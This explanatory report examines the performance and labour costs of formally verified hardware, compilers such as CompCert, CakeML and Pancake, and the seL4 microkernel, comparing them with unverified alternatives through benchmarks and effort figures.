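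A small core can be verified without being designed in a proof assistant. Engineers developed and tested Ibex, an open RISC-V core maintained by lowRISC, in the ordinary way. Design & Reuse's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* reports proofs for a version of Ibex with extra memory protection, and an adaptation of them for the regular core. Unlike Arm's checks, these proofs hold for executions of any length. For a core this small, engineers may no longer have to choose between an ordinary design and a proof. Nobody has shown the same for a whole high-performance processor.

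### What the Spectre attacks exposed

Instruction-set models describe the contents of registers and memory but leave out how long each operation takes. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit this omission. Consider a program that contains the following check:

```
if x < length(a):
    y = b[64 * a[x]]
```

Fetching the length of a may take hundreds of cycles. To save time, the processor guesses that the condition holds and runs the second line early. Suppose an attacker has chosen an x that is too large, so that a[x] is a secret value outside the list. The processor uses the secret to choose an entry of b and loads it into its cache, a small, fast memory. When the condition turns out to be false, the processor discards y, but the entry of b stays in the cache. The attacker can then time reads from b, see which one is fast, and work out the secret.

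Throughout this, the registers and main memory contain exactly what the instruction set requires, so a functional proof of the processor would still be valid. *Verification Scripts for FM9801 Pipelined Microprocessor Design* describes a verified processor model from the 1990s that already predicted branch outcomes in this way. A proof that such a processor follows its instruction set shows that wrong predictions do not change the program's results, but not that they leave no traces in the cache.

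Intel's existing proofs had the same limitation, since they did not cover data leaks. After Spectre, Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) adapted the company's symbolic simulation to look for such leaks in an execution cluster, and found potential leaks that nobody had known about.

To rule out Spectre, a specification has to require, roughly, that an attacker cannot use timing to tell apart two runs that differ only in their secrets. Meeting this requirement can make a processor slower. Suppose a processor completes one instruction per cycle, one instruction in five is a branch, and it takes five extra cycles to learn which way each branch goes. If the processor never guessed, 100 instructions would take 100 + 20 × 5 = 200 cycles, twice as long as with perfect guesses. Practical defences are more selective and may delay only the loads that could reveal a secret, so the slowdown is smaller and depends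 on the program. An unverified processor with the same defence would slow down just as much, so verification itself does not cause the slowdown.

### Has the effort fallen?

Repeating a hardware proof takes less work than doing it the first time. Kaivola and colleagues found their work considerably easier to replicate on later processors because they could reuse the specifications, tools and proof strategies. Kaufmann and Moore, in *ACL2*, call the high cost of formal methods a "historical anomaly", which they blame on projects that keep redoing earlier work. The record of arithmetic proofs supports their argument, since IEEE 754 changes little and each new chip needs much the same theorems. The argument is weaker for parts such as branch prediction and caches, which companies keep redesigning to gain speed.

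The labour figures from Intel, Centaur and Arm all date from 2016 or earlier, before AI could write long proofs, so they do not show how much labour AI has saved. The 2026 proofs about compiled code from Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not show this either, because they assume a model of the processor instead of verifying one.

There is still good reason to expect AI to reduce the effort these proofs require. Kaivola and colleagues said finding hardware invariants was one of the two hardest parts of their work, and called it "something of a black art". A checker can test whether a proposed invariant holds at the start and is preserved by every clock cycle. Wrong proposals are therefore easy to reject, and an AI system could try many without anyone having to trust it. AI could also ease the shortage of experts that led Arm to avoid theorem proving.

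## Verified compilers since 2005

People usually prove things about a program's source code, but the processor runs the machine code that a compiler makes from it. A compiler bug can therefore break a program whose proof is sound. One remedy is to prove the compiler correct too, which researchers had done for very simple languages since 1967. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French institute INRIA began developing CompCert, an optimising C compiler with a correctness proof, in the mid-2000s. *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* (2021) describes it as the first such compiler mature enough for industry.

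Verification's effect on performance is easier to measure for compilers than for kernels, because one can compile the same program for the same processor with a verified and an unverified compiler, then time both executables. The compiler's own speed matters less, since a program usually runs far more often than it is compiled.

### What CompCert guarantees

In 2009, Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, wrote S ⇓ B to mean that program S runs with observable behaviour B. This behaviour consists of the program's input and output, together with whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong", for instance by reading outside an array. The theorem is that for every source program S, compiled program C and behaviour B other than going wrong,

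if compile(S) = C and S ⇓ B, then C ⇓ B.

CompCert's correctness theorem guarantees nothing about the compiled program if the source program can run into undefined behaviour. The theorem also allows the compiler to reject programs, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, and only testing can show that CompCert accepts useful ones. The observable behaviour that the theorem covers does not include running time. Very slow machine code would therefore still meet the specification, and the speed of the code CompCert produces depends on which optimisations its developers managed to include.

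The 2009 version of CompCert translated C to assembly code in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages. Each pass made a modest change, such as replacing C's various loops with one simpler kind. If two passes each preserve a program's behaviour, running one after the other preserves it too, so the team could prove each pass correct separately. Some intermediate languages differ only slightly, but the team kept them distinct because this made the proofs easier. The many small passes slowed compilation, but CompCert still took no more than about twice as long as GCC, the standard free C compiler, at its first optimisation level (-O1).

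For each pass, the team could either prove its code correct or use translation validation, in which a verified checker examines the output of unverified code. Register allocation, which decides where to keep each variable, uses both methods.

### Register allocation as an example

A program may have any number of variables, but a processor has only a few registers, its fastest storage. Variables therefore have to share them. Take this fragment, with two registers, r1 and r2, and x already in r1:

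```
a = x + 1
b = x * 2
c = a + b
return c
```

The second line still uses x, which is in r1, so the compiler puts a in r2. Nothing uses x after the second line, so b can overwrite it in r1, and c can then overwrite b.

CompCert finds this out by working backwards through the code and noting which variables are "live" at each point, meaning later code still needs their values. It then builds a graph with an edge between any two variables that must not share a register, in this case x–a and a–b. Choosing registers then means colouring the graph so that no edge joins two variables of the same colour.

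Good colourings are hard to find and the usual method is hard to prove correct, but a colouring is easy to check. In the 2009 version, unverified code chose the colours, and a verified checker then checked that the two ends of every edge had different colours and that each variable had the right kind of register, since integers and floating-point numbers use different ones. If a check failed, compilation stopped.

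The team still had to prove that a program with a valid colouring behaves like the original. The proof runs the two programs side by side and relates their states by an invariant. A natural first attempt would require every variable to have the same value as its register. But after the second line r1 contains b, so this is false for x. The invariant that works is

value of v = contents of v's register, for every variable v that is live at that point.

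The team then showed that each kind of instruction preserves this relation.

With a checker, developers can keep improving the unverified part without changing the proof. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) describes two further optimisations that Jean-Baptiste Tristan verified this way, and conjectures that checking would be simpler than direct proof for several others. The checker runs only during compilation, so it does not slow the compiled program, though it can lengthen compilation, as it did in Rinard's experiment.

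### The gap in 2009 and afterwards

Leroy compared CompCert with GCC 4.0.1 on a 2 GHz PowerPC G5 processor. On average, CompCert's code was 7% slower than GCC's at -O1 and 12% slower at -O2, but more than twice as fast as GCC's with no optimisation (-O0). The test programs included encryption, compression, sorting and a ray tracer. Leroy's team assembled this suite itself because the standard ones used C features that CompCert did not support, and Leroy thought the suite was too small to draw definite conclusions from. The compiler and its proof came to 42,000 lines and took about three person-years.

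Several later measurements allow a rough comparison over time. The CompCert manual gives figures against GCC 11, released in 2021. *Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler* (Bonneau, Boulmé and colleagues, 2023) tests Chamois-CompCert, a version from the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble with more optimisations. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) times CompCert 3.17 against GCC 15.2.

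| Measurement | Processor | GCC setting | Extra time taken by the verified compiler's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leroy, 2009 | PowerPC G5 | -O1 | 7% |
| Leroy, 2009 | PowerPC G5 | -O2 | 12% |
| CompCert manual | ARM Cortex-A72 | -O1 | about 10% |
| Bonneau and colleagues, Chamois | Kalray KV3 | -O2 | 8% |
| Bonneau and colleagues, Chamois | ARM Cortex-A53 | -O2 | 10% |
| Bonneau and colleagues, Chamois | Intel Xeon | -O2 | 21% |
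| Bonneau and colleagues, Chamois | Rocket (RISC-V) | -O2 | 29% |
| Wang and colleagues, 29 small programs | AMD Ryzen 9 | -O2 | 26% |

The last figure follows from their finding that GCC's code took 0.796 times as long as CompCert's. They also timed six larger programs, the only ones in a standard industry suite that are written entirely in C and that CompCert can compile. CompCert's code took 1% longer on SQLite, a database, but 39% longer on a compression program and 119% longer on a particle simulation. Each of these programs ran only once per input, so small differences in their times mean little.

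Ordinary CompCert has apparently not closed the gap with GCC in 17 years, and has probably fallen somewhat further behind at -O2. The measured gap at -O2 rose from 12% to 26%, while the gap at -O1 hardly changed. GCC has certainly improved at -O2, where since 2022 it has used vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. But the test programs and processors also changed. Bonneau and colleagues' results for one compiler in one year range from 8% to 29% depending only on the processor, so a change of processor could account for most of the apparent increase.

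### Optimisations that arrived late

CompCert's manual still lists no loop optimisations, and notes that programs with a lot of matrix arithmetic lose the most performance. The Verimag group has tried to add the missing optimisations, mostly by pairing unverified optimisers with verified checkers.

One of its additions is instruction scheduling. Ordinary CompCert leaves instructions in roughly the order of the source code, which wastes time on processors that execute them in order. Safety-critical systems often use such processors because their timing is easier to predict. In the left-hand version below, the processor waits for the load before doing the addition. In the right-hand version, it multiplies while it waits.

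```
u = load(p)          u = load(p)
v = u + 1            w = a * b
w = a * b            v = u + 1
```

The checker runs both versions on symbols instead of numbers, much as Intel's tools do with circuits. Both versions end with v = load(p) + 1 and w = a × b, so the checker accepts the change. *Formally Verified Superblock Scheduling* calls this the first effective verified scheduler that can move instructions across branches. The checker lets a division move from before a branch to after it, but not the other way, because the original program might have taken the branch and so avoided a division by zero.

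Another addition moves calculations out of loops when their result never changes. This optimisation is difficult to prove correct directly, so the group combined two simpler ones. The compiler first copies one round of the loop in front of it, then removes any later calculation that repeats an earlier one. Bonneau and colleagues found that copying loop bodies and removing repeated calculations cut the cycles their test programs used by 10 to 21% on average, depending on the processor. The reduction was 16% on the Cortex-A53, so without it the gap to GCC would have been around 30% instead of 10%.

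AI can now write some of these optimisations together with their proofs. Wang and colleagues used AI agents to translate CompCert from Rocq to Lean, then gave OpenAI's GPT-6-astra 24 hours of active time to make the compiled programs faster. It added loop unrolling, instruction scheduling and a way of specialising separate paths through a program, and kept the correctness theorem intact. The 29 small programs ran in 11.7% less time than with the original CompCert, which would reduce the gap to GCC from 26% to roughly 11%. However, the AI had tuned its optimisations on the same programs used to measure them. The larger programs ran in only 6.9% less time, so most of their gap to GCC remains. Compilation also took about twice as long as with the original, mainly because the Lean version was already that slow before GPT-6-astra began optimising.

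The three person-years and the 24 hours are not comparable, because the AI started with a finished verified compiler. Wang and colleagues estimate that several dozen person-years of work have gone into CompCert, so most of that work came after the version Leroy described in 2009.

### What users get in return

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) measured the benefit of the proof with a tool called Csmith. It generates random C programs, compiles each with several compilers, runs the results and compares the outputs. If one compiler's output differs from the rest, that compiler has almost certainly compiled the program incorrectly. The comparison works only if each program has exactly one meaning, so Csmith avoids the 191 kinds of operation whose effect the C standard leaves undefined.

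In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the other major free compiler. Every compiler they tested had at some point silently produced wrong code. CompCert was no exception. One function that it compiled was

```
int bar (unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }
```

The answer should be 1, because −1 is less than both 0 and 1, but CompCert's code returned 0. This bug and five like it were in the unproved part of CompCert that reads the source program. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The assembler, the program that turns CompCert's output into binary code, caught the oversized numbers.

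All the other compilers also had bugs in the middle passes, which do most of the optimising. Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time to look for such bugs in CompCert and found none. Csmith's programs had no floating-point numbers or recursion, so this result does not cover all of C. Still, the bugs found in CompCert came from an unproved part and a wrong specification, where a proof would give no protection.

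Unverified compilers were improving as well. Yang and colleagues compiled a million random programs with successive versions of LLVM and GCC. Between LLVM 1.9 and 2.8, the rate of wrong-code errors fell from about 0.2% to 0.0002%, though it rose as high as 7.5% in between. Between GCC 3.0 and 4.5, it fell from 0.04% to 0.005%. These improvements were partly due to Csmith's bug reports. By 2011, a programmer with ordinary needs who chose CompCert gave up some speed to avoid errors that were already rare.

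### When the verified compiler is the faster one

Makers of aircraft controls and other critical systems often have to show that each piece of machine code matches the source. Bonneau and colleagues describe the conventional method as compiling with optimisation off (-O0) and inspecting some of the machine code by hand. Optimised code is much harder to match to the source, so these firms give up most of the speed that a modern compiler offers. Turning optimisation off still does not avoid every compiler bug, as Yang and colleagues found four in GCC and 19 in LLVM that appeared at -O0.

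CompCert's proof can replace much of the inspection, which lets engineers turn optimisation on. Its code takes about half as long to run as GCC's at -O0. *Formally verified compilation*, a page from AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, reports that one user's processor load was about 28% lower than with a conventional compiler. The figure is based on calculated upper limits on running time, the relevant measure for a control program that has to meet every deadline. AbsInt chose which customer's result to publish, but the result agrees with independent comparisons against unoptimised GCC. CompCert's code is slower than GCC's at -O2 but faster than the code some of its users had before.

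Speed can matter to these users too. Framatome, which supplies control systems for nuclear power stations, uses CompCert to compile programs that engineers draw as diagrams. Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, found that the resulting code did a lot of work copying signals in small pieces. CompCert's ordinary optimisations could not improve these copies, and unverified code turned them into machine instructions at the end of compilation.

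Berard and Kreckel describe new passes for Chamois-CompCert that merge neighbouring copies and use wider instructions, with a proof for the step that splits each copy into instructions. Across 82 processors in a real safety system, the functions that distribute input signals ran 1.64 times as fast on average. Sorting the signals so that more were adjacent raised this to 1.90 times. The copying had been slow because nobody had yet written this optimisation and proved it correct. The change also strengthened the guarantee by removing complicated unverified code from the trusted base. Framatome had not yet added the new passes to its production tools.

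### Other languages and hardware

CakeML is a verified compiler for a language close to Standard ML, a functional language with automatic memory management. Its proof covers more than CompCert's, extending from the program's text to the final machine code. Comparing it fairly with unverified ML compilers is harder than comparing two C compilers. CakeML's integers can grow without limit, so the code for an addition has to allow for a result too large for a register, whereas OCaml's ordinary integers wrap round. Part of any difference in speed therefore comes from the language, and another part comes from optimisation. MLton, an unverified Standard ML compiler, analyses the whole program and chooses a specialised layout for each type of data, which can save much work in numerical code.

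Pancake is a much simpler language than CakeML, intended for device drivers, and it uses CakeML's verified back end. In *Evaluating Programming Languages for Verified LionsOS Components*, Shen (2025) translated more than 20 components of LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, from C into Pancake. The components have no proofs of their own yet, so the measurements show the performance overhead of a verified compiler and its language, not of fully verified drivers.

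A direct translation of the network driver into Pancake used 25% more processor time than the C version at low loads. C compilers usually replace calls to small functions with the functions' contents, but Pancake's compiler did not. Doing this by hand reduced the overhead to 20.1%. Pancake also fetched global variables from memory every time the code used them. When Shen copied them into local variables first, the overhead fell to 6.5%, close to the 4.9% for the same driver in C compiled with CompCert.

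Shen reports that the tuned Pancake components performed within 10 to 15% of C. For the complete networking system, Pancake's overhead averaged 10.4% across all loads and 17.1% at low loads, and one component used 32% more processor time. CompCert's corresponding overheads were 5.8% and 7.5%. All versions carried the same amount of data, so a user would have noticed only higher processor use. Some of Pancake's improvement also came from handing slow operations, such as copying packets, back to C. The verified compiler's guarantee does not cover those operations, so this increased the amount of code that must be trusted.

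Pancake programs were also on average 66% longer than their C equivalents, and the compiled files were more than two and a half times as large, partly because each contained CakeML's unused memory manager. The language had no division, so Shen had to approximate it with multiplication and shifts. Shen also had to edit the binary by hand to work around a bug in the experimental compiler.

Vericert applies CompCert's approach to hardware. It translates C into a circuit design that can be manufactured or loaded onto a reprogrammable chip. Custom circuits are attractive mainly because they can do many things at once. Unverified tools schedule independent operations in the same clock cycle, but the first version of Vericert, in 2021, produced circuits that carried out one instruction at a time. If a loop has four independent operations, such a circuit needs four cycles to do them, while one from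 an unverified tool may need only one.

### Why some gaps are percentages and others multiples

CompCert's own results range from a 1% slowdown on SQLite to a slowdown of more than a factor of two on the particle simulation. The same verified compiler was used in both cases, so the difference must come from how much each program depends on optimisations that CompCert lacks.

By the formula from the first section, missing an optimisation that would halve one loop's running time makes the program take 5% longer if it would otherwise spend 5% of its time in that loop, and 90% longer if it would spend 90%. A database like SQLite spends much of its time following links between records and deciding what to do next, so even GCC can improve it little. Numerical programs repeat the same arithmetic in tight loops, where GCC can remove repeated work and process several numbers at once.

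When code from a verified compiler is only a few per cent slower, both compilers have usually produced much the same instructions, with a few extra in the verified version. Slowdowns of twofold or more tend to appear when the unverified compiler's code does several operations in parallel and the verified compiler's code does not. A verified compiler could also produce parallel code, but an optimisation that rearranges a whole loop needs a harder proof or a more powerful checker than one that changes a single instruction.

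### Checking an unverified compiler

Alive2 avoids the problem by leaving LLVM's optimisations as they are. It compares a function before and after optimisation, using a solver to check whether any input would make the new version do something the old one could not. Suppose an optimisation replaces x × 2 / 2 with x. For unsigned 8-bit numbers, which wrap round at 256, the solver could find the counterexample x = 200. The original calculates 400, which wraps to 144, and divides that by 2 to get 72, while the new version returns 200. With signed numbers in C, the same change is correct because the compiler may assume that no overflow will happen. Many compiler bugs come from fine distinctions like this, and a solver can catch the ones people overlook.

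LLVM's developers can run Alive2 on their test programs, fix the errors it finds and ship the compiler without including Alive2. The compiled code keeps all of LLVM's optimisations, and nobody has to write a proof by hand. But Alive2 checks only a limited number of iterations of each loop, so, like Arm's bounded checks, it can miss errors. A successful check of one function also does not prove that LLVM will compile other functions correctly, so users get no proof about their own programs.

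Developers can prove a theorem about one program by checking all of its compiled code, with no limit on loops. *Compiling seL4 with CompCert* explains that the seL4 team adopted this approach for its kernel after a trial of CompCert made the kernel slower and left a gap between the kernel's proofs and CompCert's. Developers of verified cryptography have often gone further and built their own code generators, because a few per cent of speed matters a lot in code that runs on every connection.

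## The seL4 microkernel since 2009

On 29 July 2009, researchers at the research centre NICTA and the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney finished proving that the C code of their kernel, seL4, matches its specification. They wanted seL4 to be fast enough for real products, unlike earlier attempts at verified kernels. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, cite the UCLA project's report that simplifying its kernel for the proof had made it about ten times slower. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Performance*, the aim was for seL4 to perform within 10% of the fastest kernels of the time.

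### Why message passing decides a microkernel's speed

A conventional operating system such as Linux runs its file systems, network software and device drivers inside the kernel. A microkernel contains only what has to run in the processor's privileged mode, chiefly the code that switches between programs, controls their access to memory and passes messages between them. File systems and drivers run as ordinary programs, so a faulty driver cannot overwrite the rest of the system. According to Heiser's *seL4* (2026), the seL4 kernel has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, and conventional kernels are roughly a thousand times the size of a microkernel.

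The kernel's small size makes a proof possible, but the system needs more messages. A Linux program calls the kernel once to read a file. On a microkernel, the program sends a message to the file system, which may send another to the disk driver, and each reply is also a message. For every message, the processor has to enter the kernel, check that the sender may contact the receiver, switch to the receiver's memory and leave the kernel.

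If a network service needs 400,000 messages a second and each takes 500 cycles, the messages use 20% of a 1 GHz processor's time. At 5,000 cycles each, the messages would need two such processors. Early microkernels such as Mach were so slow that their developers moved functions back into the kernel. Developers of the later L4 family, to which seL4 belongs, judge a kernel mainly by how many cycles it takes to deliver a message.

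### From a Haskell prototype to proved C

The team first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a language in which programs resemble mathematical definitions. A tool translated the prototype into Isabelle, where it served as a detailed design. The team also wrote a more abstract specification of what every kernel call must do. Programmers then wrote the real kernel in C by hand, following the prototype. Two refinement proofs connect the three levels. The first shows that the design does only what the specification allows, and the second shows that the C code does only what the design allows.

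One example is the scheduler, which chooses the program to run next. The specification lets it pick any program that is ready to run. The design requires it to search a set of queues from the highest priority down and take the first ready program. The C code does this with linked lists. The kernel already records elsewhere whether each program is ready, so the queues only save it from searching every program. Because the information is in two places, the team had to prove that the two always agree. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants of various kinds, which took 80% of the effort in the first refinement proof.

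Invariants also let the kernel skip slow checks. Before seL4 reuses a block of memory, it must check that nothing still refers to an object inside. Searching all of memory would be simple but slow. Instead, seL4 keeps capabilities, which give programs access to objects, in a tree, so it can quickly check whether the block's own capability has any descendants. Two invariants make this check sufficient. Every object in use has a capability, and every capability for an object inside the block descends from the block's capability, so if there are no descendants, no object in the block is in use.

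The team could have simplified the proof by generating the C code automatically from the Haskell. But this would have removed most opportunities to tune the code, and the programmers thought tuning was necessary to make the kernel fast enough.

### The fast path

Most messages between a program and a service are short, and the receiver is already waiting for them. seL4 handles these with separate code called the fast path. This code first checks that the message fits in the processor's registers and carries no capabilities, and that the receiver is waiting and has a high enough priority to run at once. If any check fails, the ordinary code handles the message. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) measured 220 cycles for a call through the fast path and 1,522 through the ordinary code.

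Other L4 kernels usually have a fast path written in assembly language. The seL4 team wrote its fast path in C so that the existing proof tools could handle it, then adjusted the source until the compiled code was as fast as the best hand-written assembly.

The fast path has to do exactly what the ordinary code does, which was awkward to prove because the two do things in a different order. When a service replies to one request and waits for the next, the ordinary code finishes the reply before it checks whether the service may wait. The fast path does both sets of checks at the start, so the team had to prove that sending the reply cannot change the result of the later check. One engineer did the whole proof in about five person-months. The proof is 5,913 lines long and covers 287 lines of C.

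### What the design gave up for the proof

The biggest loss was in handling interrupts, the signals that devices send when they need attention. seL4 keeps interrupts switched off most of the time it is running. If it broke off its work whenever one arrived, it might leave a list with one link updated and another not, and the proof would have to cover every such half-finished state. During long operations, it stops at a few chosen points where its data are consistent and checks for waiting interrupts.

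This does not slow down the average message, and L4 kernels had long worked in a similar way for speed, but it lengthens the worst case. Klein and colleagues calculated in 2014 that a device could wait up to 481 microseconds on a 532 MHz Arm processor, although the longest wait they observed was 95. They estimated that they could reduce the calculated limit to about 60 microseconds without the requirement for a proof, compared with 41 for QNX, a commercial real-time system. They accepted a limit eight times as long because each new interruption point would have needed invariants that were hard to prove.

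The proof tools also supported only part of the C language. Programmers could not use "goto", call functions through pointers or take the address of a local variable. The last rule was the most restrictive, and they got round it by passing data in other ways. Klein and colleagues did not measure how these rules affected speed. At least one workaround, a tool that generated code for packed data fields together with its proof, produced smaller and faster code than the compiler did.

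Another restriction shifted work to the people who build systems on seL4. The kernel never allocates memory for new objects itself, so programs must supply it. As a result, the kernel cannot run out of memory, and the proof does not need to cover any policy for allocating it. But developers have to manage all the memory themselves, and *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* attributes the kernel's slow adoption mainly to how low-level it is. Several projects based on seL4 were apparently abandoned after a few years.

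### Cycle counts against other kernels

The usual measure is the number of cycles a kernel needs to deliver an empty message one way, with the necessary code and data already in the cache. The team compared seL4 with OKL4 2.1, an unverified L4 kernel with an assembly-language fast path, on the same type of Arm processor.

| Kernel | Cycles per message | Compared with OKL4 |
|---|---|---|
| OKL4 2.1 | 206 | – |
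| seL4 in 2009, fast path not yet verified | 224 | 9% more |
| seL4 after corrections to the fast path | 259 | 26% more |
| seL4 in 2014, fast path verified | 227 | 10% more |
| Best unverified version of seL4 by 2014 | 188 | 9% fewer |

The 2009 version met the 10% target, but its fast path had not been proved correct. When the team tried to prove it, they found a few rare cases that the code handled wrongly. The original code had been faster partly because it lacked checks for these cases. Adding them raised the fast path to 259 cycles, and later tuning reduced it to 227.

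The last two rows compare versions of the same kernel, so they are the best guide to how much verification itself slows a kernel. The verified version needed 21% more cycles than the unverified one. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental reason why they could not verify the faster version too. But the best fast path changes with each generation of processors, and saving a few cycles does not always justify another proof. The verified kernel will therefore tend to be slower than what its developers can achieve without a proof.

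The seL4 Foundation published new measurements in November 2026. Calling a service takes 372 cycles on a 32-bit Arm Cortex-A9, 419 on a 64-bit Arm Cortex-A57, 744 on a RISC-V processor and 790 on an Intel Haswell. Cycle counts from different processors are not comparable, so these figures do not show whether seL4 has become faster or slower since 2009. Testing whether the gap between seL4 and its rivals has shrunk would require running a current rival on the same chips.

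The Foundation also describes seL4 as the world's fastest kernel at passing messages and claims that it beats other microkernels by a factor of 2 to 10, though it acknowledges that independent comparisons are scarce. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* cites a 2019 comparison by Mi and colleagues, who were developing a faster way to pass messages. They measured 986 cycles for a message and its reply on seL4, 2,717 on Fiasco.OC and 8,157 on Google's Zircon. The results support the Foundation's claim for these two rivals. They also suggest that a kernel's design affects its speed far more than whether it has a proof, since Fiasco.OC and Zircon are both unverified and differ by a factor of three.

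### From C code to machine code

The 2009 proof covered only the C code, so users had to trust the compiler, GCC. The team later removed this need by checking GCC's output with translation validation. A tool uses a detailed model of the Arm instruction set to translate each compiled function into logic, and two solvers then try to prove that the function does only what the C version allows. This work took about two person-years.

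With GCC's light optimisation (-O1), the tool succeeded on all the C functions in the original proof except a few that control the hardware directly. Developers normally compile the kernel at -O2, where GCC rearranges loops and merges functions. At that setting, the tool could check only 214 of 266 functions in 2014. Compiling at -O1 to get the stronger guarantee made the ordinary message code 15 to 17% slower and the fast path 38% slower.

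The check failed on the fast path at both settings because that code contains instructions missing from the Arm model. For the machine-code proof to cover message passing, a user would have had to switch off the fast path, and each call would have taken about 1,780 cycles instead of 220. The 10% gap with OKL4 in 2014 therefore applied to a kernel whose fast path had a proof only at the level of C.

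### Features outside the proof

The verified kernel can use only one processor core. Two cores running kernel code can change the same data at the same moment, which makes proofs much harder. seL4 has a multicore version, but the proofs do not apply to it. A program that could keep four cores busy might lose up to three quarters of its speed on the verified kernel, a far greater loss than slightly slower messages would cause.

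The team plans to run a separate copy of the kernel on each core, with no data shared between them. Mcleod explains in *Multiprocessing on seL4 with verified kernels* that this design suits verification but leaves programs to organise communication between cores, which a shared kernel would do for them. Lewis (2024) wants to reuse as much as possible of the existing proofs, which by then had more than a million lines. According to Heiser, the work was still in progress in March 2026. Trustworthy Systems' older page *Multicore seL4 Verification* lists an earlier attempt as on hold for lack of funding.

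New features can also remain unverified for years. In 2018, researchers published a version of seL4 that limits how much processor time each program can use. Cars and aircraft need such limits when critical and less critical software share a processor. The seL4 Foundation announced in *seL4 News* in 2026 that the company Proofcraft had proved this version functionally correct on RISC-V. Proofcraft still has to adapt the proof to 64-bit Arm processors.

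The proofs do not cover timing attacks, and they assume that the hardware, some assembly code and the handling of caches are correct. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* also lists the kernel's boot code and the hardware unit that controls which memory a device can reach among these assumptions. The parts without a proof are still a source of risk. Release 17.0.0 of seL4, in 2026, fixed security problems in code outside the proofs, and the Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting some of them.

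### What the kernel cost to build

The 2009 kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and its proof had about 200,000 lines, roughly 23 for each line of code. In 2014 Klein and colleagues broke down the work as follows.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Kernel design, Haskell prototype and C code | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Specifications of seL4 | 0.5 |
| Proof that the design matches the specification | 8 |
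| Proof that the C code matches the design | 3 |
| **Total for the original kernel and proof** | **22.7** |
| Later proof of the fast path | 0.4 |
| Later proofs of security properties | 4.1 |
| Later proof about the machine code | 2 |
| Later model for configuring systems, with its proof | 2 |

They put the cost of the first 22.7 person-years at $362 per line of code, or about $3.1 million in all.

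Published totals differ mostly because they include different parts of this work. Heiser gives 11 person-years for the two refinement proofs only. The 2009 paper gives about 20 for the proof, including the general tools. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives about 25 for everything from design to proof. With the later proofs, the total by 2014 was about 31.

The cost per line has also caused confusion. The $362 figure from 2014 includes the one-off cost of tools, and at the same rate the cost without them would be about $220. But microkerneldude's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post from the seL4 team, puts the cost without tools at under $400. The 2009 paper also misprinted the usual cost of certifying highly secure software as $10,000 per line. The correct figure was $1,000, which makes seL4 almost three times cheaper than such software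 rather than 28 times.

microkerneldude estimates that seL4, including its proof, cost two to three times as much to develop as Pistachio, an unverified L4 kernel from a similar university setting. Pistachio took about 6 person-years and seL4 took 13.7, excluding work on general tools, which fits that estimate. The Pistachio figure excludes the work of finding bugs later. The seL4 team found 144 bugs in the C code during the proof, after testing and early use had found 16.

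Building seL4 without its proof took only 2.2 person-years, much less than building the Pistachio microkernel. The seL4 team thinks the Haskell prototype saved time. Verification multiplied the labour of building seL4 by about six, or by about ten with the tools included. The increase looks smaller when the verified kernel is compared with Pistachio, because Pistachio took more labour to build than seL4 without its proof.

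Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel of this kind to take 8 person-years, since the tools already existed. They compared this with an estimate of 4 person-years for ordinary development and concluded that verified software takes only about twice as much work. Neither number was measured, since the first is a forecast and the second comes from a program that estimates effort from the number of lines of code.

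### Cogent, a cheaper proof with slower code

The team next tried to reduce the labour with a new programming language, Cogent. Its compiler turns a Cogent program into C and produces a proof that the C is correct. People then only have to prove that the Cogent program meets its specification, which is easier because the language rules out many kinds of error. microkerneldude estimates that this could have saved a third to half of the effort on a system like seL4.

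The team wrote two file systems in Cogent and verified two operations in one of them. The effort came to 0.6 person-years per thousand lines of code, compared with 1.4 for seL4. But the two operations together had only about 500 lines, and effort per line usually rises as a program grows.

The Cogent file systems moved data about as fast as hand-written C versions but used roughly twice as much processor time, partly because the generated code copied data unnecessarily. The developers expected to fix this by improving the compiler. Until then, Cogent reduced the work of building a file system but added runtime overhead. The seL4 team had refused to accept such overhead in the kernel and wrote its C code by hand.

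### Keeping the proof up to date

Even a small change to the kernel's code can require a new proof. Klein and colleagues found that small optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. Interrupts and virtual memory, which were added to an early version, took several person-months to build and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify. The change that needed the most proof work for its size introduced capabilities that disappear after one use. It affected less than 5% of the code but broke many invariants, and repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

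Some maintenance takes less work. The team no longer has to fix implementation bugs in the verified code, and in one case the invariants showed that a planned optimisation of about 20 lines needed only one line.

Gerwin Klein (2015), the first author of both papers, described the upkeep as significant but sustainable, and wrote that anyone who wanted an additional verified feature would have to pay for it. The work has since spread to more types of processor. Proofcraft's 2022 *seL4 verification roadmap* notes that any change to the kernel's code means updating the proofs for every verified configuration.

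The proofs grew from 200,000 lines in 2009 to about 500,000 in 2015 and well over a million by 2026, while the kernel grew only slightly. Much of this growth comes from proofs of new properties and support for new processors, so it does not mean that the original guarantee now takes five times as much work to prove.

### LionsOS against Linux

seL4 has no file system, network software or drivers, so a fair comparison with Linux needs a complete operating system on top of it. LionsOS, which UNSW researchers described in 2025 in *Fast, Secure, Adaptable*, is one for embedded devices such as aircraft controls and payment terminals. It consists of many small programs that seL4 keeps apart, so it depends heavily on messages and switches between programs.

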